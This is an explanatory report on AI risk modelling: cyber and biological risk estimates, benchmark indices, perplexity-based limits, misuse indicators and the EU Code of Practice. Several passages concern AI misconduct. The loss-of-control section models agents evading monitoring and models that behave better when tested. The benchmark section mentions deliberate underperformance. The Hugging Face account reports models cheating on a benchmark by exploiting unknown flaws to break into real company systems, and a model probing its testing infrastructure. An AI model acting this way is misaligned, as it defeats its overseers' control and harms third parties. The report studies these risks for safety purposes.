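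When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. If an expert puts an attack's success rate at 30% and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 cases, it counts as six successes in 20. If six of the next ten real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes 12 out of 30, or 40%. If the analyst trusted the expert more and gave the opinion the weight of 200 cases, the same evidence would raise the estimate only to about 31%.

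So far, this is more a design for a calculation than a finished calculation. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into the probabilities such a network needs. Even a complete network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

### Orders of magnitude

All these methods examine a few dangers closely. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead cover many dangers roughly, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer to the wrong one. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft.

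Assessors work through a list covering an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and consider what harm becomes possible. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm and choose levels of severity and likelihood. Benchmark scores, red-team results and theoretical arguments count as evidence for these choices. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

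The harm can occur without an attacker. In one example, many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic systems with the same bias, doctors adapt to them, and one group of patients gradually gets worse care.

Each level is a band roughly an order of magnitude wide, because Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities for unprecedented events falsely precise. With bands this wide, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a risk is acceptable. For example, if a risk has a likelihood of 0.1% to 1% a year and a severity of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, expected deaths could be anywhere from 1 to 100 a year, which could be above or below a limit of 10.

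Bands can also hide a change or exaggerate it. With likelihood bands of 0.1–1% and 1–10%, the sixfold rise that Righetti's reviewers expected, from 0.1% to 0.6%, would stay within the lower band. The fivefold rise in the other biological study, from 0.3% to 1.5%, would move the risk up a band.

When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons as in a Delphi study, then choose the highest reasonable estimate instead of averaging. This is prudent for a single estimate, but if they chose a probability twice the average at each of five steps, the product would be 32 times as high as with averages.

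| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Largest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Laboratory trials, population figures, past terrorism | Yearly chance of an epidemic; expected deaths | How many people would try |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A hypothetical test result | Yearly chance of an epidemic | The entire estimate |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Past attacks, expert cost estimates, hacking tasks | Possible savings at each stage | What a solved task saves |
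| Jackson and colleagues | Tests, crime data, expert opinion | Probability that AI has crossed a threshold | The network's structure and the weight of each source |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Tests, incidents, theoretical arguments | Bands of likelihood and severity | Which harms to examine, and which band fits |

The two biological methods produce numbers that a regulator could compare directly with a yearly tolerance, but bands are enough when a risk is far above or below the tolerance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five increasingly detailed levels of analysis, from naming the worst case to drawing a family of curves that show how likely each amount of harm is and how sure the analyst is. A developer could start with bands and use more detailed levels only for risks near its tolerance.

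### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop or correct it. No criminal has to choose the system as a tool, so the number of attackers and their attempts drop out of the calculation. *R-BED* (2026) uses an equation for losses from a system's failures that fits this case:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity of the harm

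The paper warns that this is not a validated forecasting model. The method is also hard to use, as a hypothetical example shows. A company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a year. An agent tries to evade its monitoring in one of every 100,000 tasks, and 1% of these attempts cause serious harm. The company can therefore expect ten attempts and 0.1 incidents of serious harm a year.

But the agents are copies of one model, so they may all share the same fault. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that the model never evades monitoring and a 10% chance that it does so in one task in 10,000. The average is still 0.1 incidents a year, but the company doesn't know whether to expect no serious incidents or about one every year.

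The baseline is also zero, so the tolerance has to apply to the whole risk, and crime statistics can't supply a starting figure.

A capability benchmark measures only what a system could do if it tried, so evaluators also need to know what it is inclined to do. If they run 3,000 independent, realistic tests and see no attempt to evade monitoring, they can be 95% confident that the system makes such attempts in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks. That still allows up to about 1,000 attempts in a million tasks. The true rate could be higher if the system recognises tests and behaves better in them.

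*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers. Estimating each step more carefully can't settle a dispute about what the steps are. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system might fail in a way that nobody had put in the diagram.

Some researchers therefore leave out the probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses systems-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts map who or what is supposed to control a system and look for ways that control could become unsafe. They might find that alerts about an AI agent go to a team with no authority to shut it down. A company can fix that without knowing how likely the agent is to misbehave, but it can't use the finding to show that the risk is below 1% a year.

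## Can many evaluation results be combined into one indicator?

In the cyber risk models, each risk factor depends on at most one benchmark, and the only result that counts is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve. Evaluators now have many more cyber tests than these risk models use, and the best AI models score close to the maximum on some older ones, including Cybench. A combined index works well for tracking progress across these tests. It is a weaker basis for estimating harm, because an attack needs particular skills and an index doesn't show which of them an AI model has.

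### Ranking the tasks

Reducing a benchmark to one task works only if a model that solves a hard task also solves the easier ones, so Murray and colleagues have to rank the tasks by difficulty. For BountyBench, they had a language model produce four rankings and merged them with a Borda count, which adds up each task's positions and sorts the tasks by their totals.

Suppose three of the four lists rank task X as easiest and task Y second, while the fourth ranks Y first and X tenth. X's positions add up to 13 and Y's to 7, so a Borda count ranks Y as easier, even though three of the four lists rank X as easier. This is an improvement if the fourth list reflects a real difficulty that is missing from the others, but not if it contains a mistake. A Borda count also can't remove a mistake that appears in all four lists, which is a real danger when one language model produced them all. Murray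 and colleagues report that experts' rankings agreed well with the automated ones, but people and AI models often find different tasks hard.

The way a score is converted into a task also matters, because the same results can imply very different levels of ability. Adding up ranks put the best BountyBench agent of late 2025 at task 14. The method used for Cybench, which assumes that the solved tasks were the easiest, would have put the same agent at task 5. The hardest task it actually solved was number 41.

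Rounding adds another error. The human experts gave estimates only for the tasks ranked 3rd, 16th, 31st, 42nd and 47th, so rounding down from 14th should give the 3rd. Murray and colleagues instead used a flaw in the program LibreChat, which they rank 13th in their explanation and 16th in their table of tasks. They probably confused two flaws in the same program.

### Overlapping and missing tests

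Using several benchmarks for each risk factor would make the result less dependent on one ranking, but experts would have to make many more estimates. The 50 estimates that each ransomware expert made would become 250 with two benchmarks per factor and 1,250 with three. Murray and colleagues suggest asking only about the combinations most likely to matter, or inferring a single underlying ability from all the scores.

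More tests don't always provide more information. A model that does well in one hacking competition will probably do well in another, so the second result adds little. Adding more hacking competitions also can't make up for a missing test of social engineering.

Averaging scores doesn't correct errors that affect every test at once. If evaluators give a model poor tools or too little time, or if the model deliberately underperforms, all its scores may be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that once risk models include this possibility, it will influence the result more than any other parameter.

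### Three ways to combine scores

An invented example shows what an average can hide:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 90% | 50% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 80% | 50% |
| Attacking a network | 10% | 50% |
| Deceiving people | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

If an attack needed all four skills, and each score were the chance of success at one step, attackers would succeed 1.4% of the time with model A and 6.3% with model B, even though the two models have the same average score. The average also depends on which tests exist. If evaluators added a second set of hacking puzzles and both models repeated their first scores, A's average would rise to 58% and B's would stay at 50%, although the new results would add no information.

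A developer could instead act on the highest threshold that any test triggers, so that a low score on one test can't cancel out a high score on another. But if 60% on any test required stronger safeguards, model A would need them and model B would not, even though B is more useful for this attack. Adding tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%.

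The most sophisticated option is a latent-variable model, which treats test scores as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *θ*, each test has a difficulty *d*, and

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *θ*))

For a puzzle test of difficulty 0 and a network test of difficulty 3, this gives:

| Ability | Puzzle test | Network test |
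|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

The puzzle test can barely distinguish an ability of 4 from one of 6, but the network test can. An analyst can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of scores, even if some are missing. A model that has taken only the network test still gets a place on the scale, provided enough other models have taken both tests. The analyst also no longer has to assume that a model which solves hard tasks always solves easy ones, only that it is more likely to solve the easy ones.

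In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested a related method. They combined each model's benchmark scores into their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, and used it to predict how well AI agents would perform.

A single ability score still can't represent the difference between models A and B. Its units also mean nothing by themselves. An expert can picture a model that gets past a web firewall, but not how much an ability score of 4 would help a ransomware gang, so someone has to translate the score back into tasks before experts can estimate its effect.

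### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses this kind of method on about fifteen cyber benchmarks to test whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was as large an advance as the company claimed. On the combined index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

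Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, partly because many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturation, so neither model had much room to pull ahead. Newer, harder tests revealed the gap. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

To build the index, Epoch AI had to decide what counts as a perfect score on each benchmark. ExploitGym, for example, gives a model 898 known software flaws and asks it to use each one to run its own code. Its creators estimated that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A raw score of 39% therefore counts as 60%. Setting the maximum anywhere from 50% up gave similar results. Epoch AI was less confident about CyberGym, where it set the maximum at 95% but suspected that models had effectively reached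 the limit already.

As a risk indicator, the index is narrower than its name suggests. It mostly measures exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), and none of its benchmarks tests social engineering. One benchmark tests defence, so a model could raise its score on the index by getting better at detecting attacks.

The index is also a poor measure of how well models find new flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill still had room for higher scores. Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance in that skill. In curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. An analyst who used the index to raise the estimated chance of success at every step of an attack would be assuming improvements that nobody had measured.

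### Time horizons

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

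In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a model family starting at 16 minutes would need almost two years to reach eight hours. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 was among the best models available.

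Those results also put Mythos Preview at the limit of what the tasks can measure. There are only six long tasks, too few for a reliable estimate, and none takes longer than 12 hours. AISI could calculate a horizon only because its token budget lowered the models' success rates. Without the budget, the rates were too high to calculate one.

Hours are easier for experts to work with than points on an index. An expert could reasonably estimate how much a ransomware gang would gain from an assistant that reliably does a day's technical work. However, AISI measured human times for only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A long task may also be tedious rather than difficult, which is a problem with First Solve Times too. And because the tasks are self-contained exercises, time horizons, like Cybench, are a weak guide to messy operations inside a real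 company.

### When an indicator tops out

In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" both Cybench and CyberGym. A model can saturate a benchmark without scoring 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible to solve. It is harder to judge whether BountyBench is saturated. The risk models use a BountyBench score of 12.5% from October 2025, and even then the benchmark's public leaderboard had no results for newer models. Epoch AI's index also doesn't include BountyBench.

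Newer tests left more room for scores to rise. CyScenarioBench requires a model to carry out a whole operation, and Epoch AI listed scores of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 steps leading up to full control of a program.

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must plan and carry out a long attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI therefore planned harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

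Results on a range also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve with more, especially for recent models. A low score may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

Once an indicator is saturated, the risk estimate based on it is at best a minimum, so safeguards chosen to meet a risk tolerance may be too weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a risk model links the top Cybench level to $100 million of added damage a year, and the tolerance is $50 million. Safeguards must then stop half of the added damage. A later AI model that could cause $200 million would get the same top score and the same safeguards. If those still stopped half of the damage, $100 million would remain, twice the tolerance. If the tolerance were $120 million, the estimate would never exceed it, so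 no safeguards would be required, however capable AI became.

In SaferAI's small-firm ransomware model, only the factors linked to Cybench, such as encrypting files, have clearly reached this point. Anyone updating the model today would set those factors at or near the top level, but without a recent BountyBench score, they would have to guess the level of the other factors.

A latent-variable model can help an evaluator move to a new benchmark. If enough AI models have taken both Cybench and ExploitGym, an analyst can place the two tests on one scale and apply the risk estimates made for Cybench to ExploitGym scores. This works only for levels of ability that the experts considered. Murray and colleagues suggest that analysts could extend the relationship between scores and risk beyond those levels, but doing so would miss any sudden jump in what attackers can do. Asking experts about the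 new tasks is safer. Since that can take weeks or months, a developer should start well before models reach the top of the old test.

### Limits based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a single indicator that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction.

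*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, under which developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

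Loss has one clear advantage over the cyber tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But Lorica also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A risk model based on perplexity would have given both models about the same estimate.

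Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also game the measure.

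Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into the other stages of training.

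Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 15 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Measuring loss per character would correct for this.

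Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the perplexity limit.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help as one part of a larger scheme, and Pachocki's own proposal refers to perplexity "and other measurements". A risk tolerance would have to rely mostly on those other measurements, because nobody has yet estimated how much more damage ransomware gangs would cause with a model whose loss was 0.68 instead of 0.70.

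## Which indicators warn before harm, and which only record it?

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator records harm or misuse that has already happened. Benchmark scores are leading indicators of cybercrime, because evaluators can test a model before criminals get hold of it. A victim's repair bill is a lagging one. Other signals fall in between:

| Indicator | When it appears | What it misses | Who holds the data |
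|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Often before a model's release | Whether criminals will use the model, and how well | AI companies and evaluators; often public |
| Uplift study | Weeks or months after a model is ready | Attackers unlike the participants, and newer models | Whoever ran the trial |
| Misuse attempts in company logs | During the attempt, if the company detects it | Undetected misuse, and private copies of open models | Each AI company, mostly in private |
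| Criminals' adoption of AI tools | Weeks or months after it begins | Use that leaves no trace | Security companies, AI companies, police |
| Exploited software flaws | Days to years after a flaw becomes public | Attacks by phishing or with stolen passwords | Governments and security companies; partly public |
| Recorded incidents | After the harm | Attacks that victims hide, and AI's part in others | Victims, police, incident databases |
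| Losses | Months or years after the harm | How much of the loss AI caused | Victims, insurers, police |

The delays are approximate, and the same signal can be early for one firm and late for another. When attackers first exploit a flaw in a popular program, they have already harmed someone, but firms that haven't installed the fix still have time to do so.

*The PPOu Framework*, by Goldstein and Sastry, puts evidence about malicious use in a similar order: whether an AI system could do the harmful task at all (plausibility), how well it does the task (performance) and whether people use it for that task (observed use). The cyber risk models described so far take their evidence about AI almost entirely from performance.

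### Early signals need more guesswork

An analyst who estimates yearly ransomware damage from a Cybench score has to judge how much the tested skill helps inside a real network and then estimate all four risk factors. If each of these five judgments is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and all the errors are in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 7.6. Usually some errors would cancel out. An analyst who starts from a count of successful attacks has to estimate only the cost of each attack and the share that would have happened without AI. Two errors of the same size make that estimate wrong by a factor of 2.25 at most.

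Loss figures give a better estimate of harm than benchmark scores, but they arrive after the damage. In the earlier invented scenario, AI added $138 million of ransomware damage a year. If loss figures took 18 months to reach a regulator, gangs would already have caused about $207 million of extra damage. A regulator who acted on the benchmark score could have prevented some of it, but might also have restricted a model that hardly helped criminals. Early signals therefore seem best suited to steps that a company can easily reverse, such as further tests or limited access, while late signals are useful for correcting the risk model.

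### Misuse logs and threat reports

An AI company can see misuse on its own servers while an attacker is still preparing. It rarely learns whether the attack worked, because the attacker carries it out elsewhere. The victim's security firm sees the break-in but often can't tell whether AI was involved.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some of this threat information through a private channel, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee by Meserole (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum. The public mostly gets accounts of selected cases. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents to scout targets, exploit flaws, move through networks and steal data, and that relatively unskilled criminals have sold AI-generated ransomware. These are steps in SaferAI's risk models, so the cases confirm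 that AI can help with them. But nobody can use the cases to check the models' numbers without a count of attempts.

In one of the better documented cases, which Google reported in May 2026, a criminal group used AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, and the group planned to use it in a mass campaign. Google's analysts inferred AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting and a severity score that the AI had made up. The group's mistakes probably interfered with its plan, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

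A KRI based on losses might have recorded nothing here, while a count of AI-built exploits would have gone from zero to one. That count is unreliable, though, because the criminals might have hidden AI's role if they had tidied up their code. Google also reported a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, according to TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg*. A developer would need to turn that phrase into a number to set a threshold on criminals' adoption of AI.

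### Twice as many software flaws

Exploited flaws are easier to count, because several organisations keep public lists. In 2026 researchers used AI to find far more flaws than before. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 newly recorded flaws by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, whose own count had just passed 100,000, said attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has been steady. Its list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, up from the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added in all of 2025.

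Suppose a developer had set three KRIs, each with an alarm if the figure for 2026 rose at least 50% above the one for 2025:

| Indicator | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November | Change | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 | +103% | Yes |
| Exploited flaws | 884 | 1,363 | +54% | Yes |
| Exploited share | 1.8% | 1.4% | −24% | No |

The share of flaws that were exploited fell in a year when the number of exploited flaws rose by half. The share can help a security team decide how many new flaws need urgent attention, but the number is a better indicator of harm because every exploited flaw gives attackers another way in.

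Exploitation can also accelerate while the share of flaws exploited stays steady. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, also about 1.4% of those recorded. If the November figure uses the same rules, attackers exploited another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. But Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several lists, including VulnCheck's, had only 674 for the first eight months, so either exploitation surged in the autumn or the counts use different rules.

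Whether the 50% alarm goes off depends on which list is used. Cisco's Talos unit found that additions to the US government's list had risen 37% in a year (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). That would not have set off the alarm. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 212, or 67% more than in 2025, which would have set off the alarm.

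All these counts are incomplete for recent months. Garrity found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known attack, down from 120 in 2025, and notes that exploitation can come years later. Suppose attackers will eventually exploit 200 of the 10,000 flaws recorded in one month, half of them within 80 days. An analyst who checks on day 80 will find that 1% have been exploited, but the final share will be 2%. Some attacks are never discovered, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its totals for past years can change as investigators find old incidents.

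The speed of exploitation is another possible KRI, and it also depends on the definition. The median time to exploitation fell by a third, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at its 2024 and 2025 level of about 200 per half-year. A Recorded Future adviser quoted by Carrier Management (2026) said that the average time to exploitation had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The 24-hour average and the 80-day median almost certainly describe different sets of flaws.

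### Better detection and false alarms

Much of the rise in recorded flaws comes from better searching. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, by Talos's count, and issued 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited one of them, according to Hinton. When a company finds and fixes a flaw before attackers do, customers who install the fix become safer, so recorded flaws can rise while risk falls.

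Slow patching can make the same discovery dangerous. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the median time organisations take to install a fix at 43 days, up from 32. Patching time could serve as an external control indicator, because it measures how quickly defenders benefit from what researchers find. In the same survey, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of data breaches. This percentage is a lagging indicator, and it doesn't show how many of those attackers used AI.

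Changes in procedure also affect the counts. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which increases the number recorded but not the number exploited. For this reason, Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of recorded flaws that are exploited, which VulnCheck puts at 1.4%.

Some entries are false. In July 2026 the US and Dutch cybersecurity authorities repeated a warning about a flaw in the database software SQLite, with the maximum severity score of 10. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* that an AI had invented the flaw and that SQLite's creator had to press for the entry's removal. Published attack code is no more reliable as an indicator. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers often find fake AI-written exploits for well-known flaws, and that their most common reason for rejecting a code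 repository is that it contains no exploit.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They acted without human direction and used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. Carrier Management reports that the intrusion took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI intended them to stay inside an isolated test environment.

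Epoch AI argues that earlier tests had shown the models could do this. In the UK AI Security Institute's trials, GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, a job that would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which tests AI models' cyber skills, found that the same model had discovered new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting the company's benchmark. Many of the test results involved chaining exploits to gain increasing access, as the models did at Hugging Face.

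There was less warning that the models would choose to attack a real company. The closest sign came when the Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing infrastructure and triggered a security alert. A near miss like this is a leading indicator of what a model is inclined to do.

Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure and concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict. The relevant tests are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. A probability published before the event would be much better evidence that the indicators worked.

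The case also falls outside SaferAI's cyber models, which start from a number of criminal groups. The attempt to measure a leading indicator caused the incident, so a developer needs to meet its containment KCI during evaluations as well as after release.

The models' abilities were more surprising on some tests than on others. In June, Meserole told Congress that they were in line with a long trend. The evidence included an early 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of that year, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached 93%. On Epoch AI's cyber index, by contrast, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. A developer that had planned its cyber safeguards around the general trend might have finished them too late.

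### Revising thresholds after release

Campos and colleagues suggest that developers use their logs to track real incidents after release, and set some KRI thresholds directly on those incidents in case the original risk model was too optimistic. If cyber incidents caused by language models passed such a threshold, the developer would add safeguards. The developer has to specify which incidents count. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts incidents into six kinds, including misuse, attacks on AI systems and failures of human oversight, and only some of these are relevant to a model of ransomware.

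Before release, a developer could write down what its logs should show if the risk model is right. In an invented case, it expects 500 ransomware-related attempts a year and a detection rate of 20%, and therefore 100 detections. The logs then show 200. Either criminals are trying twice as often, or an improved filter now catches 40% of attempts and nothing else has changed. The developer can estimate the true number from

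attempts = detections ÷ detection rate

A red team could measure the detection rate by making disguised attempts and counting how many the filter catches. If the rate is still 20%, criminals made 1,000 attempts, and if it is 40%, they made 500. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the red team imitates real criminals.

If attempts have doubled, the unmitigated risk at every benchmark score has doubled too. In the earlier example of a 1% tolerance and safeguards that stop 80% of attacks, the KRI threshold was the score linked to a 5% risk. That score now corresponds to a 10% risk. The developer has to lower its KRI threshold to the score that used to correspond to a 2.5% risk, or raise the share of attacks its safeguards stop from 80% to 90%. It may have to restrict a model already on sale, even though the model's score hasn't changed.

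The abilities of open-weight models are another external KRI. In July, Epoch AI reported an estimate that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before it. No open-weight model had yet matched GPT-5.6 Sol. Once one does, criminals may switch to private copies of it, and misuse detections at the large AI companies may fall while attacks increase.

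## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The indicators and tolerances described so far come from researchers' proposals and companies' own policies, but in the European Union some of the same steps now have a legal basis. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A company that follows it must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is and define in advance what it will accept, though it doesn't have to use numbers for either.

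### Who has to follow it?

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes specifically from the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, public safety or society. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the legal threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) during training. The European Commission can add models below the threshold if they have similar capabilities. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

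Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show compliance with the AI Act by following the Code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta announced before the first signings that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

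### From a list of dangers to an estimate

Before it releases a model in the EU, a signatory has to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
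- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds.

It is unclear whether every attack in SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios would count under the Code. The phishing scenario, in which an amateur changes the bank details on an invoice, is hardly sophisticated, yet it had the largest estimated increase with late-2025 AI. But the Code's definition of cyber offence includes lowering barriers to entry and scaling up attacks, so a company that left out phishing would have to explain why.

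To analyse a risk, the company combines general evidence, such as incident databases and expert panels, with tests of the model itself, which can include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations.

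The company then builds a risk model, which the glossary defines as a structured way of specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. SaferAI's Bayesian networks would qualify, but so would a written account of how a ransomware gang might use an AI model at each stage of an attack.

However, the company's methods must be at least "state of the art", which in the Code means the forefront of research and goes beyond what companies accept as best practice. This standard could rise without any change to the text, and a purely verbal account might no longer be enough if quantitative cyber models became recognised as state of the art. They probably haven't reached that point, since SaferAI's own researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

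The company uses the risk model to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It can express the estimate as a single score such as "moderate", a verbal combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros. The verbal forms can hide large differences. If "unlikely" covers anything from 0.1% to 10% a year, the expected damage from an "unlikely" attack costing €500 million could be anywhere from €0.5 million to €50 million a year.

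### What makes a risk acceptable?

Each signatory writes acceptance criteria into its Framework, the document that explains how it manages systemic risk. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include "systemic risk tiers" defined by what a model can do, though a signatory may add risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

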